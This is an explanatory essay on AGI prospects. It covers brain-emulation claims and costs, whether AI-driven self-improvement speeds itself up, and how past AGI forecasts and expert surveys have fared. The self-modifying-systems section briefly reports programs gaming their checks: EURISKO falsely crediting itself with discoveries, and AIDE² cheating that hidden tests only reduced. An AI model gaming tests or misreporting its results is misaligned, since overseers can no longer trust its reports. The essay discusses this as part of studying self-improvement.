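In early March 2026 a co-founder of Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, posted a video of a simulated fly moving around a virtual world. The company claimed to have connected a complete emulation of a fruit fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. According to Carboncopies, Eon's chief executive then seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, and the posts received millions of views.

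Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It calls the simulation "very much a work-in-progress" and acknowledges that the fly builds directly on other groups' connectome and brain models.

Neuroscientists asked how the brain in Eon's fly model controlled the body. A real fly's brain sends commands to a nerve cord, similar to a spinal cord, whose neurons control how each leg moves. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* reports that Eon's model seemed to have no nerve cord, so other software had to turn the brain's signals into steps. If so, realistic walking is weak evidence that the brain model is right.

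*The digital sphinx*, a research paper, makes this point with an experiment. The researchers attached the connectome of a roundworm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly's body through an artificial network, then trained that network by trial and error to reproduce a fly's walk. The artificial network can learn to produce the walk whichever brain is attached to it. A better test of an emulation would be to silence particular neurons in the model and see whether its behaviour changes as a real fly's does when the same neurons are silenced. Shiu's team tested some of its predictions this way. Carboncopies, which wants emulation to succeed, also rejected the upload claim and called for agreed criteria.

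Eon has said it wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years. The press report *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* calls that timeline "to put it generously, ambitious". Nobody has yet mapped even 1% of a mouse's brain at the level of synapses.

### What a mouse or human brain would cost

In 2023 the medical charity Wellcome published a plan for mapping a whole mouse brain, described on its *Scaling connectomics* page. According to Schons, the imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes five years. Human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years.

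He now thinks a mouse connectome is possible in about five years for $100 million, mainly because of three new techniques. Researchers can swell brain tissue to about 20 times its normal size, so that faster and cheaper light microscopes can see the connections. A non-profit called E11 Bio labels neurons with combinations of proteins, making each one easier to tell from its neighbours. Google's PATHFINDER, an AI system released in 2025, corrects many of the tracing errors that people used to fix.

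The effect of PATHFINDER is easy to estimate. Schons says it can proofread 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain would take

$$\frac{4.5 \times 10^{11}}{67{,}200} \approx 6.7 \text{ million hours}$$

or about $67 million at $10 an hour, a typical rate for outsourced proofreading. Google's researchers reported an 84-fold improvement in throughput. Without it, the same work would cost about $5.6 billion, a little less than the bottom of Wellcome's range. AI has therefore removed most of the expected cost of a mouse connectome, provided that PATHFINDER works as well on a whole brain as on the high-quality samples its developers used.

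The other techniques also need much more development. E11 Bio's demonstration covered about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, or 1/45,000 of a mouse's brain. Modified viruses carry its labels into neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that even one of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5–20% of brain cells.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the cost of mapping a neuron will fall to about $1 by 2030.

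| Cost per neuron | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| $100 (recent work on young zebrafish) | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 (projection for 2030) | $70 million | $86 billion |

This projection is optimistic. The cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in the recent zebrafish work, halving roughly every five years. To reach $1 by 2030, it would have to halve every nine months. PATHFINDER's gain is large enough to make such a drop conceivable, but mapping a human brain would still cost far more than any single neuroscience project so far. Imaging a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 of today's electron microscopes.

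AI has done less to relieve the shortage of recordings of neural activity. Microscopes can follow about a million neurons at once in a mouse's brain, but only near the surface, because the tissue scatters light. AI may eventually help researchers infer what the other neurons do. In 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on recordings from eight mice, and it could predict how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex would respond to videos outside its training data. The network imitates the neurons' responses without copying the circuits that produce them, so it is a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, not an emulation.

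The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that full emulations of a fruit fly and a young zebrafish are three to eight years away. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost for animals of that size in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Schons expects human emulation "likely in the next few decades" but not in the next few years. He and his co-authors want the field to attract more people and money, so their estimates are probably not too pessimistic.

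A human emulation in the 2030s would require much faster progress than any of them describes. If researchers started mapping a mouse brain in 2027 and finished in five years, as Schons thinks possible, they would then have to work nearly 2,000 times as fast to map a human brain by the end of 2039. They would still have to turn that map into a working model. No one has begun mapping a whole mouse brain. The largest current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres, about 2% of a mouse brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that changes at the US National Institutes of Health in 2025 seem to have affected funding for one of these projects.

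## Whether self-improvement speeds itself up

Researchers have made brain mapping much cheaper by using AI to proofread the tracings. AI companies also use AI in AI research, and forecasters disagree about whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from a charity that gives career advice, argues that companies cannot keep increasing their computing power and research staff at current rates much beyond 2030. After that, progress slows unless AI does enough of the research to keep it going.

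### The return on research

The return on research, *r*, is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Software has doubled in efficiency when it does the same job with half the computation. If *r* is 2, doubling the total research effort makes the software four times as efficient.

Suppose AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed. To double efficiency again, the AI researchers have to multiply the total effort by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new work as the last. But the last doubling also lets twice as many of them run on the same chips, so they work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

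$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

times as long as the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If *r* is 1.4, the next one needs 1.64 times as much work, but the work goes twice as fast, so it takes 9.8 months. If *r* is 0.7, it needs 2.69 times as much work and takes 16.2 months. Ten doublings would take just under five years in the first case and more than 53 years in the second. When *r* is 1, every doubling takes 12 months. So *r* quantifies the premise Good left unstated, at least for software.

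Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues from past data that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI has automated AI research. Forethought's second paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulates this feedback loop with a fixed number of chips. The papers are not independent, since both draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, according to the second paper's introduction. A commenter on LessWrong objected that half the inputs to one of the second paper's estimates came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess.

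Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* separately for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their ranges fall on both sides of 1, and they warn that the data on research effort and its results are very imperfect.

A simpler calculation shows how much depends on those data. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that when efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that research effort triples every year, roughly in line with estimates for staff and chips. They also list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, some covering only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text, and others covering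 every stage. Combining these estimates with the assumed growth in effort gives a wide range for *r*.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain in efficiency per year | *r* | Next doubling, after one of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 | 39 months |
| Pretraining, leading models | 2.5 times | 0.83 | 13.8 months |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3 times | 1.0 | 12 months |
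| All stages, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.14 | 11 months |
| All stages, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 8.4 months |

Cunningham and colleagues use a return of 1 in their own calculations, but research effort may recently have grown much faster than they assume. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. If results have not sped up to match, the return is lower than the table suggests.

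The table's first two rows come from a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that new algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. This is a problem for any model that holds hardware fixed, because if better algorithms pay off mainly in bigger runs, progress will slow once companies stop adding chips, however many AI researchers they have. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a more hopeful reading, in which researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their employers were buying more chips every year and had little reason to look for any other kind.

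### Programs that test changes to their own code

One program is easier to study than a whole field. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine that relies on tests instead of proofs. The system begins with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. This agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

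1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier ones. It favours agents that score well and have few descendants, but any agent in the archive has a chance.
2. The chosen agent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, which produces a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more. The strongest agents then attempt another 140.

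Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects. The first agent solved 20% of the tasks, and the best later agent solved 50%. The best agent could view part of a file, replace a few words without rewriting the rest, and make several attempts at a problem before choosing the best one.

The agents changed only the code around the language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and could not alter the archive or the rules for picking parents. A run took about two weeks. The new code also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model it had not been developed on. With that model, the first agent solved 19% of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

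Yampolskiy's standard for recursive self-improvement is that a system "gets better at getting better". Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this by having the original agent make all the modifications. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, whereas the full system kept improving. This suggests the evolved agents were better at modifying code as well as at solving tasks, but it doesn't show that each improvement came sooner than the last.

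Zhang and colleagues think language models have probably seen SWE-bench problems in training. Because the same model powered the first agent and the last, this exposure probably raised both scores more than it widened the gap between them. A more serious problem is that picking the best of 80 agents partly selects for luck. On Polyglot, a benchmark that uses several programming languages, the winner solved 38% of the 50 tasks the system had used to compare agents, but only 30.7% of the full set. The first agent solved about 14% of both, so the apparent gain was nearly a third smaller on the full set.

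AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, rewrites other programs but not itself. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one routine used in training its Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training time by 1%. Gemini models had proposed the changes, so they slightly sped up the training of their successors.

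Other self-modifying systems differ in how they search or in how much of themselves they can change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reviews the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that guides its search by how productive an agent's whole lineage is, because a high-scoring agent can have poor descendants. Gödel Agent (2024) and Hyperagents (2026) can edit the procedure that modifies them, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

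Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese review of the field up to November, gives the results of several more. AIDE² ran unattended for eight days and found seven improvements to itself. ELITE raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, another set of software tasks, from 60.0% to 85.6%. Neither changed its language model. A method called Self-Rewriting has a model edit its own parameters, the numbers that training sets. A model with 27 billion parameters improved over eight successive rounds, gaining 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse.

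All these systems need a reliable way to tell whether a change has helped. Checking can be expensive, and in one study that Huxiu cites, it took 75–94% of the cost. A program may also learn to satisfy the check without improving. An earlier Huxiu review, *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), recounts how EURISKO, an early 1980s program that modified its own rules, falsely credited itself with discoveries. Hidden tests reduced such cheating in AIDE² but did not end it. According to the same review, nobody has shown that AIDE²'s improved versions are better at making the next improvement.

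Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed the published experiments and found that some systems improve how they produce later changes in limited settings. None of the experiments shows unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

### AI research inside the companies

In a slower but more important loop, AI companies use language models to help build the next ones. People still choose the goals and decide which results to pursue. Nearly all the figures on this loop come from the companies, which have a stake in how fast they appear to be moving.

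Anthropic rates its own research and development on a scale, devised by the research group Epoch AI, that runs from work done without AI to work AI does without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area Anthropic measured.

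The 26% figure is hard to check. Anthropic calculated it from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to rate work done by AI is risky. Anthropic's evidence in February was thinner. Its judgment at the time that its latest model could not easily replace entry-level researchers rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a non-profit that tests how capable and dangerous AI models are.

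OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. An agent's day is probably worth much less than a person's, though, because agents often had help. When they succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, somebody had stepped in at least once in over half the cases.

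A later report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives success rates for agents working on their own. Between March and October 2026, the rates rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models.

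OpenAI itself warns that research as a whole will probably speed up by less than these figures. As agents take over the easier tasks, the remaining ones take up more of the researchers' time and delay the rest of the work.

Original research seems to be one of the harder parts to automate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a benchmark on which AI systems rerun published studies from the original code and data. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training method as good as one that people had just published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This early result rests on a single human method, and another choice might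 have given a different figure. But it comes from outside the AI companies and tests the skill that AI would need to do the research alone.

The strongest evidence of acceleration so far is a study that Anthropic commissioned from METR, published in November 2026. METR spent 11 weeks on interviews, confidential research and data on unreleased models. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this share was very uncertain. It also said that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the essential stages of training entirely on its own.

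Outsiders cannot fully check these findings either. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it might help competitors. The study also appeared two weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

People call both of these loops "recursive self-improvement", but they mean different things by it. According to METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), some people count any feedback from AI to AI research, while others require growth faster than exponential, or research with no people in it. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask whether AI progress would keep getting faster if companies stopped adding staff and computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

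For this to happen, the product of three quantities has to be greater than 1:

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first is the return on research, *r*. The second is how much an increase in AI's capabilities adds to research effort, and the third is how much an increase in software efficiency adds to capabilities. If research is fully automated and hardware is fixed, the second and third multiply to 1, and the condition becomes *r* > 1. People still do much of the research, so a better model adds less to research effort than it would under full automation.

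Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their estimate, a model gains about 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. With *r* at 1, the feedback sustains itself only if each additional point raises research effort by at least

$$\frac{1}{1 \times 6.5} \approx 15\%$$

They then estimated how much each point has actually raised productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI on engineering tasks. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have needed to become about nine times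 as productive.

This is consistent with METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed. On these figures, the product of the three quantities is about 0.56. When people raise efficiency by 1%, the better models add another 0.56%, which leads to a further 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. Feedback of this strength can more than double what people achieve, but it fades if they stop adding to the effort.

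The calculation could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Research also depends on computing power for experiments, so total effort rises by less than staff productivity. On the other hand, 9% is an average since early 2025, and a point seems to be worth more now than it was then. *r* matters just as much. If it were 2.1, as in the last row of the table of returns, the product would be about 1.2, and the feedback would already be sustaining itself.

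METR calls the calibration "very loose" and says nobody can rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Cunningham and one of his co-authors, Parker Whitfill, work at METR, so the November study and this calculation come from connected groups.

### What could cut an acceleration short

Even if the feedback becomes strong enough, it may not stay strong. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts the computation for that process by a factor of 100, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training becomes almost twice as efficient. Any large further gain would have to come from the process that AI cannot improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows.

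*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot in an orchard that quickly picks the apples it can reach and leaves the higher ones to people. A METR experiment fits this picture. Programmers had made the training of a small language model 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR gave six AI models one of the later versions to improve, with budgets of up to $10,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports only small gains. METR estimated, very roughly, that people needed $2,500 worth of work for each further 1% gain, so $10,000 of their work would have bought about 4%. The AI models might well have done better on a program that nobody had already optimised.

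An acceleration could also be too narrow to produce AGI. AI makes the most progress where a computer can check the answer, as in code and much of mathematics. It might become extremely good at making algorithms faster without learning to handle unfamiliar situations or judge which questions are worth asking. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, although a narrow system might discover a method that makes AI generally more capable.

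Companies and governments may also decide to slow the loop down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI's experience shows that partial restrictions may achieve little. In August it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments, and over the following week its computing for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. But its researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

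### How this compares with what AGI researchers predicted

Yudkowsky's 2002 account of a seed AI describes the companies' self-improvement loop fairly well. As he expected, the loop began while AI was still well below human level overall, with people doing most of the important work and AI first taking over tasks whose results are easy to measure.

He and Schmidhuber both imagined a program that would work directly on its own code. Today's models began instead as large networks trained on text, and most of what they have learned is stored in billions of parameters that neither the models nor their developers can read the way a programmer reads code. When Claude helps improve Claude, the result is usually a new model that people train over months on many chips. Each round therefore takes far longer than the minutes a program might need to adopt a faster algorithm. The systems that do edit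 their own code have mostly left the underlying model unchanged, and they accept changes based on test scores rather than proofs.

The central claim of the intelligence explosion hypothesis was that self-improvement would speed itself up, and the evidence for this is still incomplete. AI has probably made AI research faster, and METR estimates that it has done so by a good deal at one company. But the number of researchers and chips was also growing quickly, so nobody has yet seen how AI progresses when AI is the only thing improving. Yudkowsky's ladder question is therefore still open, because people have so far helped with every improvement.

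## How dated predictions of human-level AI have done as a group

Nobody can yet tell whether brain research, larger models or self-improvement will produce AGI in the 2030s. But people have published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of those dates have passed, so those forecasts can be checked.

### The 95 dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala studied a collection of 257 predictions about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered from the literature for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities.

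Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, the 50% year if they gave probabilities, and the median answer for a group of experts. Some forecasters gave dates only for machines somewhat below human level or far above it. He left those dates unchanged because there were about as many of one kind as of the other.

These rules affect the results. A prediction of AI "in about 100 years" and one of AI "within 100 years" may mean much the same thing, but the second is a range, so Armstrong's rule could put it 50 years earlier. AI Impacts later removed duplicates and other doubtful entries and added a few predictions, which left 65. Their median was 2030 under Armstrong's rules and 2037 under AI Impacts' own way of reading the statements.

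Forecasters' dates were commonly 50 years apart, but Armstrong and Sotala still found a cluster. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had shown no advantage over other people, and that recent predictions might well suffer from the same errors as the failed ones.

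The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks. The failed group includes only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012, so it was bound to consist mostly of short-range ones. A 1990 prediction of AI in 2040, for example, could not be in it. A correct forecast can also have the same range as a wrong one. If AGI arrives in 2030, a 2010 prediction of that date will have been right. Its range was 20 years, the same as that of a failed 1970 prediction of AI in 1990.

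### Why forecasters get so little practice

Armstrong and Sotala also had a theoretical reason to expect poor predictions. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they repeat the same task and soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain knows the result the next day. After a year, she can check whether it rained on about 70% of the days when she gave that chance, and adjust her forecasts if it did not.

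Someone who predicted in 1995 that human-level AI would arrive in 2020 had to wait 25 years for a single result, and then learned only that the date was too early, not by how much. Human-level AI has never been achieved before, and experts disagree about what would count as achieving it. Armstrong and Sotala found only one feature of the task that clearly favoured the forecasters, which was that everyone expects some errors.

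Forecasters can get more feedback by breaking the problem into parts and making shorter-term predictions along the way. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, does this with a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. For one question, panelists predicted the length of the longest software task that any AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

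The best model could manage 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's prediction and only 18 minutes below the experts'. The forecasters had expected much slower progress, and they learned this within weeks. But correcting such short forecasts does not necessarily make a person good at forecasting 20 years ahead.

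### The mislabelled experts

Armstrong and Sotala's finding about experts is invalid because they misread their spreadsheet. AI Impacts noticed that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. One column recorded how each person had arrived at a date, using eight categories such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Of the 95 predictions, 62 were labelled "expert authority", the same number as the supposed experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

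"Expert authority" seems to have meant that a date rested on an expert's unexplained intuition, whether the forecaster was that expert or relied on one. AI researchers who gave reasons for a date, such as Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, therefore ended up among the non-experts, while the journalist Brad Darrach was among the experts. Kurzweil, Moravec, Schmidhuber, Good and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were in both groups, because each had relied on intuition in one place and on something else in another. Given this overlap, the similarity between the two groups' dates is not surprising.

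AI Impacts found only about ten obviously misplaced entries and 30 that were doubtful for other reasons. The two groups were still too muddled to show whether expertise matters. Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the collection by field. He published only percentages, so the counts in brackets are inferred from them.

| Forecasters | 10–25 years ahead | 75 years or more ahead |
|---|---|---|
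| AGI researchers | 54% (7 of 13) | 8% (1 of 13) |
| Other AI researchers | 27% (6 of 22) | 23% (5 of 22) |
| Futurists | 47% (7 of 15) | 20% (3 of 15) |
| Others | 13% (1 of 8) | 50% (4 of 8) |
| All | 36% (21 of 58) | 22% (13 of 58) |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years ahead. With so few predictions, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about one time in nine. But AGI researchers also gave earlier dates in the surveys. Armstrong thought every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead.

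People outside the field sometimes give earlier dates than experts, as a larger comparison shows. *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) describes a poll by the computer scientist Toby Walsh. The median year was 2061 among AI experts, 2065 among robotics experts, and 2039 among 548 people who had been reading online about a poker-playing program. The "others" in the table had chosen to make a public statement about AI, and some of them probably did so because they doubted it.

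Experts and laypeople give different dates in at least some samples. Nobody has shown from these data that the experts' dates are more accurate, and the argument about feedback still applies to both groups.

### Whether forecasters expect AI just before they die

A popular explanation for optimistic dates is that forecasters hope AI will save them from death. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired magazine, called this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. It says that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own expected lives, just in time to save them.

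Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Of the predicted dates, 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. That is about what chance would produce. If the gaps between predicted dates and expected deaths were spread evenly over 50 years, a ten-year window would include 11 of the 55.

The law also implies that older forecasters should expect AI sooner. A 30-year-old who wanted AI to arrive just within their lifetime would predict it about 50 years away, and a 70-year-old about 15 years away. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait, which is practically zero. The hope of living longer may have influenced some individuals, but it does not explain the group's dates.

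### Whether human-level AI is always twenty years away

Another explanation is that forecasters have an incentive to say "in 20 years". That date makes their work sound important now, and they will probably retire before the prediction can be checked. If every generation does this, the predicted date will keep receding.

Forecasters who kept postponing AI could have produced the cluster of predictions 10 to 25 years ahead, but forecasters who agreed on a fixed date could have produced it equally well. A forecaster who always predicts AI for 2025 is looking 25 years ahead in 2000 and 10 years ahead in 2015, so the forecast stays in that range for 15 years although the date never moves. People made most of the predictions in the collection within about 20 years of one another, so a fixed date could account for the cluster.

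Comparing predictions made in different years can show whether forecasters as a group have held to a fixed date or kept pushing it back. The predicted wait would shrink by a year every year if the date were fixed, and stay the same if the date moved back a year every year. AI Impacts found a correlation of 0.13 between the year of a prediction and the length of the wait, which is closer to what a receding date would produce. This evidence is weak because individual forecasts differ by 50 years and most were made within a short period.

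The six predictions from before 1980 stand out. All of them gave a wait shorter than the median for the whole collection, which was 30 years. If each had an even chance of being below the median, the probability of this would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 1.6\%$$

All six dates had passed by 2010, and the forecasters were too optimistic. Later forecasters generally allowed more time.

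The number of predictions that have come due since 2012 is uncertain, but the summary figures put limits on it. At least half the dates in Armstrong and Sotala's original collection were for 2030 or later, so at most 47 of the 95 predictions could have come due by late 2026, up from 15 in 2012. AI Impacts' version includes 18 predictions made before 2000, with a median date of 2024, so about half of those have come due. By the stricter definitions of human-level AI, all the predictions that have come due were wrong. But someone who predicted 2024 in the 1990s might turn out to have been off by only a few years, a much smaller error than that of someone who predicted 1980 in the 1960s.

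### How survey dates have moved

Surveys give a better view of changing opinion because they put one question to many people at a known time. In the earliest, in 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 people, mostly computer scientists, at a lecture series in London. According to AI Impacts, he defined human-level AI as a computing system with intelligence "at adult human level". Fewer than a third expected such a system within 20 years, nearly another third chose 50 years, and the rest thought it would take longer, so the median answer was 2022.

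Michie's 67 respondents were much more cautious than the people who published predictions at the time. Early AI researchers got their reputation for wild optimism partly from the few who published. But nearly two-thirds of the respondents chose dates that have now passed, and no machine was generally accepted as equal to an adult in 2022.

Since 2016, AI Impacts and its colleagues have surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares the first three rounds. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio, gives the results of the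 fourth, which the researchers carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

| Year of survey | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of machines doing every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Years ahead | 45 | 37 | 24 | 18 |
| 50% chance of machines doing every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so these years are not quite the median answers. Small differences between sources come from rounding. For example, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives a wait of 36.6 years, or until about 2059, the year Portfolio uses.

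The predicted date for human-level AI moved from 2022 in Michie's poll to 2061 in the 2016 survey, a shift of 39 years over a period of 44. AI researchers as a group pushed back their forecasts almost as fast as time passed, although the two surveys used different questions and samples. Since 2016 the predicted date has moved earlier. By 2024 the expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 18, when it would have been 37 if the date had stayed at 2061.

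Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to the others, so the change of sample does not seem to explain the shift. Opinions probably shifted because researchers had seen language models do things they had not expected until much later.

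Their predictions for particular tasks moved much less. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier and those for 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year. Grace and colleagues compared the dates for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that 15 had moved later. The dates for automating surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople had also moved later, while the date for automating AI researchers had moved earlier. So researchers did not change their dates for human-level AI simply because they expected every step toward it to come sooner.

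### How much depends on the question

A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. Yet in 2023 the forecast date for every occupation was about 70 years later than the date for every task, and in 2024 it was 56 years later. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ. Respondents who got the question about occupations had first estimated dates for four particular jobs and for one they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think of difficult cases. Only respondents who got the question about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

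Smaller changes to the question also affect the forecasts. Half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, while the others gave probabilities for fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, the first method gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 17 years, and the second gave the same chance within 34 years. That difference is larger than the 13-year shift since the previous survey. The shift is still real because each survey used both methods, but no single year, including 2047, precisely measures what AI researchers believe.

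A slightly higher threshold can have a similar effect. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and his colleagues surveyed 164 people at three AI conferences. The respondents gave even odds that within about 33 years one broadly capable system could do 90% of the tasks people are paid for. For 99% of the tasks, they expected it to take about 56 years, 23 years longer. People at a meeting that included the AGI conference again gave earlier dates than people at the two general conferences.

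Some forecasts extrapolate from experts' estimates of past progress instead of asking them directly about the future. Hanson asked roughly ten AI experts how much of the distance to human ability their own subfields had covered in the past 20 years. About half of the answers were between 5% and 10%. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. When Grace and colleagues asked a similar question in 2023, extrapolation gave a median of only 19 years. Progress between the two surveys may explain part of the difference, but an estimate that can fall from centuries to two decades is not much more reliable than a direct guess.

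### Dates from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave later dates than the AI authors had in 2024. The panel forecast when a commercial AI system would beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

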